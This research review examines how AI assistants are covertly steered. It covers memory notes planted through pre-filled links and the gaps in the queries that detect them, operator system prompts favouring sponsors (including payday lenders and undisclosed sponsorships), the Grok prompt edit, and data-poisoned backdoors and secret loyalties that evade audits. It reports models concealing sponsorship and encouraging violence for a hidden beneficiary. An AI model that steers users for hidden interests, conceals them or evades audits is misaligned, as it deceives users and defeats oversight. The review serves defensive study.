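Many of the low starting rates reflect neutral answers. GPT-4.1 mini took no side in 95% of its answers about candidates when its memory was clean, but it supported the candidate favored by the planted notes every time once they were added. A model's usual caution about politics may therefore offer little protection once its memory contains an opinion.

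The notes were less effective against well-known facts. When they supported conspiracy theories about famous historical events, the model agreed in only 28% of answers, compared with 63% when the researchers replaced the famous names with invented ones. Planted notes also affected emails the agent drafted for the user. When the user expressed no opinion, at least 93% of drafts favored the planted opinion. Even when the user held the opposite view, GPT-5.5 weakened the user's view in at least 87% of drafts.

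These rates are for an attack in which the user had installed a doctored add-on that controlled which posts the agent saved and how it worded the notes. Without the doctored add-on, one model favoured the planted side in only 3% to 22% of answers, and in three of the four subjects it did so less often than with a clean memory. Simply posting opinions for agents to remember seems to have little effect.

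All the real cases that Microsoft and Reflectiz describe are commercial. In a hypothetical example from Microsoft, a planted note makes a reader's assistant take most of its news from one outlet. A partisan news site could attempt this with the same button, and models' tendency to judge news by the outlet's name might help it. The experiment on political questions shows that such steering is possible, but it doesn't show that a party or state has tried it.

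### Searching links for tell-tale words

A security team can search for evidence of these buttons because the link usually contains the full request. Microsoft published queries that search a company's emails, Teams messages and record of clicked links. The queries select links whose web address contains one of seven names, such as "chatgpt" or "claude", and extract the pre-filled request. They flag the request if it contains "remember", "memory", "trusted", "authoritative", "future", "citation" or "cite". These rules give the following results for some plausible links.

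| What the link does | Asks for a lasting preference | Flagged | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asks ChatGPT to remember a shop as a trusted source | Yes | Yes | Contains "remember" and "trusted" |
| Makes the same request in Google's AI Mode | Yes | No | Google's address is not on the list |
| Makes the same request to Grok through x.com | Yes | No | Neither is x.com |
| Asks Claude to favour a shop from now on | Yes | No | Contains none of the seven words |
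| Makes any of these requests through a shortened link | Yes | No | The link hides the address and the request |
| Asks ChatGPT to summarise a paper and cite page numbers | No | Yes | Contains "cite" |
| Asks Perplexity about an article on the future of rail | No | Yes | Contains "future" |
| Asks ChatGPT to adapt a recipe for an allergy | No | No | Contains none of the seven words |

The missed links are realistic. Yesilyurt's post includes examples for AI Mode and for Grok through x.com, and recommends link shorteners for tracking clicks. Microsoft tells users that "always" and "from now on" are warning signs, but its queries include neither phrase. The queries would also miss requests in other languages.

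The search can produce false alarms just as easily. Microsoft gives "cite sources when summarising research" as an example of an ordinary saved instruction, yet it would trigger the search if it appeared in a link. Adding more words to the search would catch more planted requests but also more innocent ones, and Microsoft doesn't report how many flagged links turned out to be harmless. Even a correct match shows only that someone received or clicked a link. Someone has to check the assistant's memory to find out whether it saved anything.

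### Reading and deleting stored notes

Many assistants let users view saved notes in the settings. Microsoft advises users to delete any notes they don't remember creating, and to consider clearing the memory after clicking a questionable link. It also suggests asking the assistant to explain a suspicious recommendation. This is less reliable, because Davidson and colleagues found that models' stated reasons often don't match what changed their rankings.

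A saved note that praises an unfamiliar company is easy to spot, but one that resembles the user's own taste is harder for both people and software to detect. *CAPTURE* (Hossain, Shayoni and Morol, 2026) describes an assistant that has learned to give a user detailed explanations and then reads that the user wants short ones. The user may have changed jobs or been joking, or a document may have planted the claim.

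Two simple clues are the source of the new claim and the time since the user last confirmed the old preference. Let δ measure how differently these clues are distributed for genuine and planted changes, from 0 if the distributions are identical to 1 if they never overlap, when an attacker imitates genuine changes as closely as possible. Hossain and colleagues prove that, for any rule based on these clues alone,

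share of planted changes accepted + share of genuine changes rejected ≥ 1 − δ.

For example, if δ = 0.3, a rule that accepts only 10% of planted changes must reject at least 60% of genuine ones. The buttons are hard for such rules to handle because the planted request comes from the user's own account.

The researchers' own system also considers the conversation history and asks the user when it is unsure. Planted claims affected its answers in 11.5% of attempts, compared with 20% for a filter that checked only the source, and it adopted more of the user's genuine changes than the filter did. The rate rose to 24.7% when an attacker had a copy of the system and adapted to it, and the source-only filter was then slightly safer.

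Another approach is to have a language model read each note as the agent saves it. The filter in *MEMORY Wins All* caught 82.1% of planted notes overall, but only 69.3% of those about brands and 63% of those about policy issues. It also wrongly flagged 5.6% of clean cases. If 10 of 1,000 saved notes were planted, the filter would catch about 8 of them and wrongly flag about 55 others, so only 13% of the flagged notes would really be planted. It might raise more false alarms on real memories, because the researchers measured false alarms on neutral online comments, while people's genuine preferences also favour particular brands and parties.

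Deleting a planted note may not remove all of its influence, because an agent that acts on the note may record what it did and so create a second note with the same content. With the unrefined instructions in Yang and colleagues' experiment, such copies appeared in 18% to 40% of the later tasks for which the agent retrieved planted material. In most of these tasks the original was also present, but in up to 8% the agent used only copies. A user who finds one suspicious note should therefore look for others that repeat it.

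One can check whether a note influenced an answer by removing it and asking again. Hossain and colleagues' system does this for every note it cites and drops the citation if the answer stays the same. A user can do the same by hand, but answers vary between runs, so they should ask the question several times with the note and several times without it.

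## Steering by the company that runs the assistant

Users can often read and delete an assistant's saved notes, but they usually can't see or edit its system prompt. Models are supposed to follow that prompt, so an operator who wants to favour a sponsor or a political party can simply tell the model to do so, whereas a seller has to trick it. Defences against prompt injection don't protect users from this, because they are meant to stop outsiders from overriding the operator's instructions.

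An operator can also insert an advertisement. The model never reads an ad that separate software places beside a finished answer, but an ad in the text it reads before answering can change the answer, even when nobody has asked the model to promote anything. Both can look the same to the user.

The user cannot compare the answer with the one the same model would have given without the instruction or the ad. A drop in quality is also unlikely to reveal the steering. *Ads that Talk Back* (2024) reports that prompting models to serve ads lowered their scores on certain benchmarks by only about 2%.

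Three situations differ in what the user knows and who decided to steer the assistant. In disclosed advertising, the company tells the user that a sponsor has paid. In undisclosed steering by the operator, the company decides to favour someone and presents the result as impartial advice. In an unauthorised change, an employee edits the instructions against the company's rules, deceiving both the company and its users. The same sentence in a system prompt could appear in any of these cases. Disclosure can also be partial, since a "Sponsored" label reveals a payment but not that the assistant has instructions to argue for the product.

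### A hint about sponsoring airlines

*Ads in AI Chatbots?* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tests how models respond when an operator's interest conflicts with a user's. A user asks a travel site's assistant to recommend a flight. The system prompt names some sponsoring airlines and encourages the model to favour them, but doesn't require it to. The model can recommend a sponsored flight or an unsponsored one that costs little more than half as much. The researchers chose the sponsors at random for each trial so that models' existing preferences among airlines would average out.

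Of 23 models, 18 recommended the expensive flight more than half the time. The rate was 83% for Grok 4.1 Fast, 70% for Qwen 3 Next, 50% for GPT-5.1, 37% for Gemini 3 Pro and 28% for Claude Opus 4.5. A model acting only in the buyer's interest would almost always choose the cheaper flight, so the hint probably accounts for most of each rate. A model might also treat a high price as a sign of quality.

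Models gave worse advice to people who seemed well off. They recommended the sponsored flight 64.1% of the time to users whose messages suggested a privileged background and 48.6% to those who seemed disadvantaged. To find out what drove the choice, Wu and colleagues then varied the user's stated wealth w and the site's commission rate r. With c₁ as the price of the sponsored flight and c₀ as the price of the cheaper one, they modelled the probability of a sponsored recommendation as

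σ(α + β(c₀ − c₁)/w + γrc₁),

where σ converts any number into a probability. The constant α captures the model's general readiness to recommend sponsors, β its sensitivity to the user's extra cost as a share of their wealth, and γ its sensitivity to the commission. An extra $700 is 14% of $5,000 but only 0.35% of $200,000. Most models responded to the user's cost, and fewer responded consistently to the commission. The operator's request seems to matter more than how much the operator earns from it.

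In another test, the user asked to book a flight with a particular airline that wasn't a sponsor. Every model brought up the sponsored alternative at least some of the time, and Grok 4.1 Fast always did. The models did not misstate prices, flight times or stops, but some described the sponsored flight more favourably than the requested one. Grok did this in about 95% of cases, and Claude Opus 4.5 almost never did. When models mentioned the sponsored flight, they failed to disclose the sponsorship in 65% of cases on average. Claude Opus 4.5, which favoured sponsors least in the first test, failed to disclose it in 98%.

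The most harmful test involved payday loans, which are short-term, high-cost loans that can trap borrowers in debt. A user in financial trouble asked for advice, and the system prompt encouraged the model to promote well-known payday lenders when this was necessary for the user's benefit. Claude Opus 4.5 almost never recommended the lenders. The other nine models in this test did so in at least 60% of trials, even though the condition in the prompt gave them a reason to refuse.

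An operator can also use the system prompt to protect the user, but this doesn't always work. When told to act only in the customer's interest, many models recommended the sponsored flight less often but rarely stopped entirely. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini mostly recommended it more often, in many cases over 90% of the time. An operator that wants to protect users would therefore need to test its own assistant.

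### Asking for a comparison

*Just Ask for a Table* (Maier, Sopa and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiments on ten open-weight models, which anyone can download, and on two models from the original study, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o. The open-weight models chose the sponsored flight 46.9% of the time on average, ranging from 17% to 81%, and the two OpenAI models averaged 53%. The user's wealth again affected the rate far more than the commission did. Raising the commission from 1% to 20% changed GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate by at most 7 percentage points, while raising the user's wealth from $500 to $200,000 increased it from 10–15% to around 90%.

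The broad finding therefore holds for a mostly different set of models, but the exact percentages depend on the LLM judge, the language model that classifies the replies. On the same 1,000 replies from the open-weight models, the sponsored rate was 47%, 65% or 71%, depending on the judge. The concealment rate varied even more, from 5% with one judge to about a third with the other two. Maier and colleagues had at first given their judge the model's private reasoning as well as its answer, and the judge counted a mention of sponsors in that reasoning as disclosure to the user.

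The researchers then tried something that the original study had not, which was to add a short request to the user's own message.

| Request added by the user | Sponsored flight, ten open-weight models | Sponsored flight, two OpenAI models |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.9% | 53.0% |
| Act as an independent adviser | 20.1% | 16.5% |
| Disregard instructions to favour sponsors | 3.7% | 1.5% |
| Pick the cheapest flight with an acceptable schedule | 2.4% | 6.5% |
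| List all flights in a neutral table, then pick the cheapest acceptable one | 1.0% | 0.0% |

The last request nearly eliminated the effect, whichever judge scored the replies. Part of that request told the model to choose on price, and this instruction worked almost as well without a table, although the paper's title credits the table. Khan and colleagues similarly found with Amazon sellers that a definite criterion worked much better than a general instruction to be unbiased.

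The remedy has limits for the same reason. It suits a choice between two similar flights, where price is the deciding factor and the model has both prices. Someone choosing a novel or a therapist can't name such a simple rule. A table also can't include an option that the operator never gave the model.

The researchers tested the request only on flights, so there is no evidence that it helps with harmful products either. In their version of the payday-loan test, which had no such request, the two OpenAI models promoted the lenders in all 200 trials and the open-weight models did so in 958 of 1,000. The researchers argue that comparison wouldn't protect someone in financial distress, which is plausible but untested. The loan counts may also be too high, because software flagged any reply that named a sponsoring lender or used a phrase such as "payday loan", even in a warning. The researchers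 checked 30 replies by hand and put the overcount below 2%, but even if they found no errors in those 30, the true rate could still be about 10%.

### Whether people notice

Users have a reason to ask for a comparison only if they suspect steering. Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, measured how often people suspect it. They ran two preregistered experiments (with predictions and methods published beforehand) on 2,012 Americans who regularly read e-books. Each participant browsed a catalogue of 5,495 Kindle titles and chose one to receive. Software had secretly designated a random fifth of the books as sponsored.

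The first experiment had 1,209 participants in three groups. One used an ordinary search page with sponsored books at the top. Another used a chatbot that showed sponsored books first but described every book neutrally. The third used a chatbot instructed to persuade people to choose sponsored books. The second experiment had 803 participants in two groups, both with a persuading chatbot. One group received a warning and saw "Sponsored" labels, while the other group's chatbot was instructed to hide its intent. The chatbots ran on five models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro.

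| What participants used | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search, sponsored books first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, sponsored books first | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with warning and labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to persuade and hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

An even split is a fair baseline here, unlike in the fitness-watch example, because the random choice of sponsors spread popular books evenly. Without any influence, people would have picked a sponsored book about 20% of the time. Position alone barely changed people's choices, in search or in chat. The large effect came from what the chatbot wrote, and it did not differ significantly among the five models.

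Salvi and colleagues found that the persuading chatbots almost always praised sponsored books and rarely fabricated information outright. People were most likely to choose a sponsored book when the chatbot attached caveats to the other books or described them flatly. These tactics predicted people's choices better than praise did, but the models chose the tactics themselves during each conversation, so this is a correlation. It still suggests why the steering is hard to notice, since a reader may be wary of gushing praise but has little reason to question a dull description of an unfamiliar book.

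Participants first reported whether they had noticed any bias. Those who had noticed some then named the books they thought the system favoured. The detection score is the share of named books that were sponsored, with zero for anyone who noticed no bias. With the openly persuasive chatbot, only 22.3% of participants noticed bias, but 80.1% of the books they named were sponsored. When the chatbot hid its intent, 14.6% noticed. The main difficulty was therefore becoming suspicious. Sponsored books sold somewhat less well when the chatbot hid its intent, because it promoted them less strongly, but people still chose them about twice as often as expected by chance.

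The labels helped less than the researchers had predicted. The fall from 61.2% to 55.5% was not statistically significant, though the data are compatible with a reduction of anywhere from zero to about 12 points. The comparison is also weaker than the others because the two groups came from separate experiments, run a few weeks apart. The detection score of 35.1% seems low for people who were shown labels. They may not have regarded an openly labelled promotion as bias.

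Participants didn't seem to regret their choices much. When offered a dollar instead of the book, 30.3% to 38.7% of each group kept the book, and the groups did not differ significantly. After the researchers revealed which books were sponsored, the share who kept theirs fell by about 5 points in the three persuasion groups and 1.2 points in the search group. Salvi and colleagues interpret these results as a sign of real conviction. But most people preferred a dollar to their book from the start, so the choice mattered little to them, and they might examine advice about a laptop or a pension more carefully. Software might also detect steering that people miss.

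### A labelled drug advertisement

The models in the book experiment were told to persuade, but an ad can influence a model without such instructions. *AI chatbot treatment recommendations are swayed by drug ads* (Shryock, 2026) describes a test by researchers at the Icahn School of Medicine at Mount Sinai. Mahmud Omar, Girish Nadkarni and colleagues published the original paper, *Ad-verse Effects*, in *The Lancet Digital Health* on November 11, 2026.

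Researchers gave 12 models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic 33 clinical cases written by physicians. In some runs, a real, clearly labelled drug ad came immediately before the case, and nothing else changed. Across 258,559 responses, the models chose the advertised drug 35% of the time without the ad and 47.6% with it. In four combinations, the rate rose from 0% to 100%.

The ad's effect varied widely between developers. According to *ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude : une publicité suffit à orienter leurs recommandations de médicaments* (2026), the ad raised the rate by more than 20 percentage points for the three Gemini models and by 3 to 18 points for OpenAI's, with no clear effect on the three most advanced Claude models. Even without the ad, the models chose the advertised drugs somewhat more often than the 25% expected from an even split among the four drugs on offer.

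The ads mostly shifted choices among drugs that were all appropriate. They did not clearly increase recommendations of unsuitable drugs or unsupported supplements. As with product listings, the influence was greatest when the options were about equally good, and a doctor reviewing any single answer would have found nothing wrong with it. Only 29.9% of the models' free-text explanations mentioned the ad, though more of them repeated its claims.

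The researchers put the ad directly into the model's input and did not measure prescriptions or patients' decisions, so the test doesn't show that ads in today's assistants change medical advice. The result applies to a commercial assistant only if its model receives the ad before answering. In that case, labelling the ad for the user won't keep the answer independent of the ad.

### What the assistants promise

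Maier and colleagues report that Google brought ads to its AI Overviews on desktop in May 2025, and that OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT in January 2026. They add that the ChatGPT ads reportedly reached about $100 million in annualised revenue within six weeks.

When OpenAI announced the test, it promised that ads would not influence ChatGPT's answers and that it would label ads and keep them separate from the answers. It also ruled out ads near sensitive subjects such as health and politics during the test. If OpenAI keeps these promises, neither the drug-ad scenario nor a chatbot that persuades users on an advertiser's behalf should occur. Anthropic went further in February 2026 and pledged to keep Claude free of ads and its answers free of advertisers' influence. Google labels ads in AI Overviews as sponsored, so users can see which links are paid for, but the label does not by itself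 guarantee that the surrounding text is independent.

Outsiders can't confirm a promise of independence by reading it, and companies can change their policies. Salvi and colleagues point out that firms now experimenting with sponsored content had earlier called chat advertising "uniquely unsettling" and a "last resort". The promises cover a company's own assistant, but a travel site that builds a chatbot on the same model writes its own system prompt, the situation Wu and colleagues tested. Whether such a site must tell its customers about sponsors depends on consumer law.

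### The change to Grok's instructions

Schneier on Security's *Could ChatGPT Convince You to Buy Something?* (2026) raises the possibility that a model's answers might favour a political party that has paid the company running it, or the political views of the company's owners. The best-known case of a political line in a system prompt involves Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI. Grok answers people who tag it in posts on the social network X.

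On May 14, 2025, Grok began bringing up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated posts, including a question about a baseball player's earnings. Users noticed because the subject was out of place, and they compared screenshots. When some asked Grok why, it replied that its creators had instructed it to address the topic. A model's explanation of its own behavior is weak evidence, but the appearance of the same subject in many unrelated conversations suggested a common cause.

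xAI confirmed the cause in a statement on X the next day. Someone had modified the prompt of Grok's reply bot at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on May 14, without authorisation. The change directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic, which xAI said violated its policies and values. Whoever made it had got around the company's review process for prompt changes. xAI promised to publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a site for sharing code, to stop employees from changing them without review, and to have a team monitor Grok's answers around the clock.

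xAI's statement establishes that an edit to the system prompt caused the replies, but it does not name the person responsible or include the inserted text. Musk, xAI's owner, had publicly made similar claims about South Africa, so many people suspected that the change reflected his views. The statement offers no way to check this. Only xAI could see who had edited the prompt and with whose approval, so the public has to take its word that the change was unauthorised.

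A less noticeable edit might have lasted longer. In February 2025, users found a line in Grok's system prompt telling it to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. An xAI executive blamed an employee who had made the change without asking. The line removed some sources from relevant answers rather than making Grok raise strange subjects, and users discovered it because they could get Grok to reveal its instructions. If political advice works at all like the book recommendations, an order to describe one party's plans flatly and another's warmly would be even harder to spot in the answers.

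Publishing a system prompt lets outsiders look for such lines and see when the wording changes. It also makes a company easier to catch if its assistant reveals different instructions. But it doesn't prove that the assistant uses the published text. The person who evaded xAI's review in May could also have kept the change out of a public copy of the prompt. An operator can also add text, such as search results, saved notes or ads, to individual conversations without it appearing in the published file.

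The cause may also lie outside the system prompt. In July 2025, the programmer Simon Willison asked Grok 4 whom it supported in the conflict between Israel and the Palestinians, and it searched X for Musk's posts before answering. Willison found no instruction to do this in the system prompt. His best guess was that the model could identify xAI as its builder and Musk as xAI's owner, and so treated Musk's opinion as relevant.

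## Preferences trained into the model, and audits that look for them

According to *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties*, xAI acknowledged that Grok 4's searches for Musk's views were unintended and attributed them to the model's knowledge of its own origins. But someone with access to a model's training data could try to produce similar behavior on purpose. The preference would then be stored in the weights, the numbers that determine how the model responds, rather than in a saved note that users could delete or a system prompt that outsiders could read.

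If some training examples praise one hotel chain whenever a traveller asks about business trips, training adjusts the model's weights, making it more likely to praise that chain too, often even when a question only resembles those in the examples. Altering training data for such a purpose is called data poisoning. The weights contain no readable list of the examples that shaped them, so an auditor who receives only the model has to infer the preference from what it does.

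### Backdoors and secret loyalties

A backdoor links a fixed trigger to a fixed output. For example, a model might recommend hotels normally until a request contains a certain odd phrase, and then always name the same chain. A secret loyalty is a trained-in disposition to covertly advance one beneficiary's interests while otherwise behaving normally, and the way the model does this can change each time. A model loyal to the hotel chain might stress price to a student and raise doubts about a rival's safety record with a corporate buyer. *How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats* explains that someone who plants a loyalty specifies a goal and leaves the model to work out what serves it, rather than specifying the behaviour as they would for a backdoor.

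A loyalty can be narrow or broad both in when it appears and in what the model then does, so many cases fall in between. *AI Integrity* (2026) attributes the difference mainly to the model's capability, since the same data tampering could produce either. A broad loyalty requires a model that can recognise opportunities and judge the risk of discovery. Researchers have built narrow loyalties, but *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* treats it as an open question whether current methods can produce broad ones.

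Definitions also differ on intent. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, a position paper for the ICML conference, defines a secretly loyal model by its effects and the lack of disclosure. The research agenda, which is the authors' summary of the paper, adds that somebody must have caused the loyalty intentionally. If xAI's account is right, nobody intended Grok 4's habit, so it counts as an ordinary bias under the agenda's definition. Testing the model's behaviour could not show whether the habit was intended, because the model would behave the same way in both cases.

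### From spun summaries to 250 documents

Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov described a political version of the backdoor in *Spinning Sequence-to-Sequence Models with Meta-Backdoors* (2021) and developed it in *Spinning Language Models* (December 2021). Because any text has several valid summaries, a "spun" model can still summarise accurately while giving the summary the sentiment an attacker wants when the text mentions a chosen name. For example, it might write positive summaries of texts that mention a certain politician.

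Conventional backdoors cause wrong answers, which an accuracy test can catch if it includes the trigger, but a spun summary would pass that test. When the trigger is a politician's name, the attacker doesn't have to supply it, because people already write about the politician. Spinning works only where more than one answer is acceptable, so it can't affect tasks with a single correct label. Most product recommendations and political summaries have several defensible answers, so users of AI agents are still exposed.

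In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Souly and colleagues trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They found that 250 poisoned documents compromised all of them to a similar degree, even though the largest models had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Researchers had assumed for years that an attacker had to control some percentage of the training data, which would make large models harder to poison.

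The figure of 250 applies to simple backdoors. Lamerton and Roger, whose audit is described below, trained a simple backdoor for comparison, and their model learned it from fewer than 1,000 examples. A narrow loyalty took tens of thousands and still appeared less reliably. *AI Integrity* also describes it as unclear whether poisoning the pretraining data can produce a sophisticated loyalty, which may require more precise changes. So a company can't count on getting a loyal model by scattering a few hundred pages across the web.

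Researchers have also built backdoors that favour brands. In one test case in *AutoBackdoor* (2025), a model names a chosen brand in reply to a broad question, such as which fast food to eat, when a trigger is present. *Exploring Backdoor Attack and Defense for LLM-empowered Recommendations* (2025) describes product recommenders that work normally until a trigger appears in an item's title. A seller who knew the trigger could use it at will. Both papers show that such models can be built, but not that anyone has put one on the market.

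### An audit for loyalty to one politician

Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, tested whether auditors could find a model's loyalty just by talking to it. They made versions of the open-weight model Qwen 2.5 with 1.5, 7 and 32 billion parameters. Each version favoured the same politician in one narrow situation. If a user held extreme views and wanted to act on them in a way that would help this politician, the model encouraged the user, even toward violence or sabotage.

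In conversations that fit this description, all three models showed the loyalty about 70% of the time. They showed it in at most 2.5% of similar conversations without the extreme intent and in at most 1% of those where another politician would benefit. In everyday conversations, their word choices barely differed from the original model's.

Lamerton and Roger then ran black-box audits, in which the auditor sees only the model's inputs and outputs. They used five fixed tests: asking the model directly about its loyalty, writing the start of its answer, writing the start of what looked like its private notes, having it continue a text outside the chat format, and having it write both sides of a conversation. Each test produced 30 answers per model. Models under this kind of pressure often invent secret goals, so an answer counted only if it matched the planted loyalty in detail. An LLM judge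 picked out possible matches, and the researchers rejected about a third of them by hand.

They repeated the tests at five levels of prior knowledge. The table covers the three main models.

| Level | What the auditor knew | Highest detection rate in any test | All tests and models together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Models can have hidden objectives | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | Models can have secret loyalties | 0% | 0% |
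| 3 | The situation, but not the politician | 0% | 0% |
| 4 | The politician, but not the situation | 17% | 4.7% |
| 5 | Both | 33% | 11.6% |

Without the politician's name, auditors got no matching answers, whether or not they knew the situation. With 450 answers at each level of knowledge, the true rate for prompts like these is probably below 1%, although other prompts might do better. Even an auditor who knew everything got a matching answer only about one time in nine.

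A few months before the audit, in January 2026, Forethought's research note *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* judged that black-box audits "could probably catch a secret loyalty" in the models of the day. The audit casts doubt on this for narrow loyalties. Auditors would have many more chances to notice a loyalty if the model favoured the politician in everyday questions about tax or housing.

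### Loyal-looking answers from untampered models

The three untampered Qwen models never produced a match on the fixed tests. Lamerton and Roger also used Petri, an automated auditor that plays the user in long conversations, but it could not reliably tell tampered models from untampered ones at the first three levels. At level 5, the researchers read the conversations themselves and found the loyal behaviour in 8 of 20 with the smallest tampered model, 10 of 20 with the middle one and 8 of 20 with the largest. However, the smallest untampered model also gave loyal-looking answers in 14 of 20.

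An auditor who tested only the tampered version might have taken 8 out of 20 as proof of tampering. A likely explanation is that a very small model has weak safeguards and will encourage an extreme user regardless of who benefits. With 20 conversations per version, the difference between 8 and 14 may be due to chance.

The researchers therefore repeated the level 5 audit of the 7-billion-parameter model with four other politicians in place of the real beneficiary. In the fixed tests, 18% of answers matched for the real beneficiary and 4% to 8% for the others. Petri's scores also set the beneficiary apart on three of four measures. When the auditor knew the name but not the situation, the comparison no longer distinguished the beneficiary from the other politicians.

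An audit's result can depend on which politicians it compares with the beneficiary. A less selective variant of the same model also showed the behaviour in 19% of conversations about other politicians, mainly ones who resembled the beneficiary. An auditor who compared the beneficiary only with close allies could therefore find little difference and wrongly conclude that the model was not loyal. Opponents are also a poor comparison, because an untampered model may already treat the two parties differently.

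### The cost of searching

An auditor who suspects nobody in particular has to try many beneficiaries in many situations. The number of audits is

beneficiaries × situations × runs per combination.

Testing 50 beneficiaries in 20 situations, with 20 runs each, takes 20,000 audits. Each audit is a full conversation that one model conducts and another grades. Running the same search on an untampered model, to see which answers are normal, doubles the total to 40,000. A test with a 1% false-positive rate would also wrongly flag about ten of the 1,000 combinations of beneficiary and situation.

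Auditors could save effort by starting with five runs per combination, or 5,000 total, and doing more runs only for combinations that look suspicious. This works well if the loyalty is easy to provoke. Five runs would miss a loyalty that appears in half of runs only 3% of the time, but they would miss one that appears in 15% of runs 44% of the time. Lamerton and Roger suggest starting with the beneficiaries who pose the greatest threat and grouping similar situations to shorten the list.

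*How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats* argues that defenders have an advantage in looking for secret loyalties, because only a limited number of states, companies and powerful people could plausibly corrupt a model, whereas a backdoor's trigger could be any string of characters. But each candidate takes more work to check, since one run is usually enough to confirm a known trigger, while confirming a loyalty requires many conversations and a comparison. The list of candidates is also much longer for a shopping assistant than for a political one, since almost any seller could be the beneficiary.

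### Checking the training data

Anyone who has the training data can search it for poisoned examples. Lamerton and Roger trained three more 7-billion-parameter models, each on data with a smaller share of poisoned conversations than the last. These models still showed the loyalty in 55.5% to 64.5% of suitable conversations, but the fixed tests at level 4 now found it at most 3% of the time. The researchers then had Claude Haiku 4.5, a small commercial model, rate 100 random conversations from each set of training data on a scale of 1 to 5 for how concerning each one was.

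| Poisoned share of the data | Poisoned conversations expected among 100 | Conversations rated 5 | Of those, poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12.5% | 12 or 13 | 7 | 5 |
| 6.25% | 6 | 5 | 3 |
| 3.125% | 3 | 3 | 1 |

Precision, the share of flagged conversations that were poisoned, fell from 71% to 60% to 33%. Lamerton and Roger argue that one correct flag is enough to start an investigation. This is reasonable for a small dataset, but the counts are very small, and the monitor apparently gave its top rating to fewer than half of the poisoned conversations.

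The check would be much harder to use on pretraining data. Suppose 250 of a million documents are poisoned. A random sample of 100 would have only about a 2.5% chance of including any of them, so the monitor would have to read everything. In the most diluted set, the monitor gave its top rating to 2 of about 97 clean conversations. At that rate, it would flag about 20,000 clean documents along with at most 250 poisoned ones.

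The poisoned conversations in this experiment encouraged political violence, which a monitor can easily recognise as concerning, but an example that recommends a hotel chain would look harmless. Parikh also found that brand preferences can shift when the training data contains almost no brands, so there may be no suspicious example or culprit for auditors to find. The later *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* argues that inspecting the content of training data is not enough, because harmless-looking data can pass on traits too. Forethought raises the possibility that developers will need to keep a record of all their training data.

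### Looking inside the model

An auditor with access to the weights can also run a white-box audit, which examines the model's internal activity as it reads and writes. Lamerton and Roger suggest that this may succeed where conversation failed, though they did not try it. A 2025 exercise by Marks and colleagues gives the idea some support. Four teams investigated a model that its makers had secretly trained to exploit flaws in the system that graded it, and three found the hidden objective. According to Lamerton and Roger, tools for inspecting the model's internal activity could recover the objective, while direct questions failed under realistic conditions.

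In *AuditBench*, a larger comparison, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, and trained them not to confess. One behaviour was a subtle preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions. Another was scepticism toward AI regulation, which appeared only when a user asked about specific legislation. An AI agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and could make ten guesses about the hidden behaviour.

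With ordinary chat alone, the agent guessed correctly in 35.5% of runs. The best tools were black-box tools that used a second model to write many varied prompts for the audited model. They raised the rate to between 51.6% and 58%. White-box tools helped a little on the models that were easiest to audit, raising the average from 40.2% to 46.9%. On the models trained most strongly against confessing, the agent did slightly worse with white-box tools than with chat alone.

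In one version of the model that opposed AI regulation, the agent found the slant in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone. Two white-box tools improved on this. The agent found the slant in 8 runs with a sparse autoencoder, which breaks internal activity into components that often correspond to recognisable topics, and in 14 with an activation oracle, a second model trained to describe internal activity in words. With the best black-box tools, it found the slant in 15. The researchers had used this version when tuning their tools, so these results may overstate the gains.

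Sheshadri and colleagues found that an agent often had the right clue but failed to use it. Sometimes it never called the tool, followed a false lead, or saw the relevant topic without forming the right hypothesis. Better agents might make fewer of these mistakes, but the November review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) still reports that tools such as activation oracles give auditing agents no clear gains. All 56 models in the benchmark had a planted behaviour, so its success rates don't measure how often the agent would wrongly report one in an untampered model.

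### Comparing a suspect with a clean model

Some white-box methods don't require the auditor to guess what was planted. Microsoft's *detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) announced research toward a practical scanner for open-weight models. The scanner, by Bullwinkel and colleagues, tries to extract poisoned training examples that the model has memorised. *ToxScreen* (2026) points out that the scanner assumes one fixed trigger phrase at the start of the prompt. That assumption doesn't hold for a loyalty that depends on a user's situation.

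Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, compare the suspect with a clean public model. They first train the clean model to reproduce the suspect's internal activity on roughly 10,000 ordinary prompts. The clean model learns how the suspect handles everyday requests, but never sees the rare situation that activates the planted behaviour. The researchers then give both models 518 groups of ten new prompts and measure how far their internal activity still differs. For each group, they calculate

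z = (group's average difference − average difference on ordinary prompts) / standard deviation on ordinary prompts.

A high z means that the suspect behaves on this topic in a way that the clean model did not learn from everyday requests. About 5% of groups, or 26 of the 518, would have a z above 1.645 by chance.

One of the test models favoured redistributing wealth, but only if the user claimed to work for the federal government and asked for a policy position. Prompts that met both conditions had a z of 7.0, and similar prompts that did not had a z of 3.7. The raised score on similar prompts is useful because an auditor who doesn't know the trigger may test a related topic, notice the score, and investigate from there.

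The method produces a ranked list of topics, and a person still has to work out what is wrong with them. It is also unsuited to constant preferences. If a model favours one brand in every shopping request, the ordinary prompts will include shopping requests, the clean model will learn the same preference, and the difference between the two models will disappear. A brand or party would gain most from such a preference. In a trial with one planted behaviour, training the suspect model to evade the method also weakened the behaviour.

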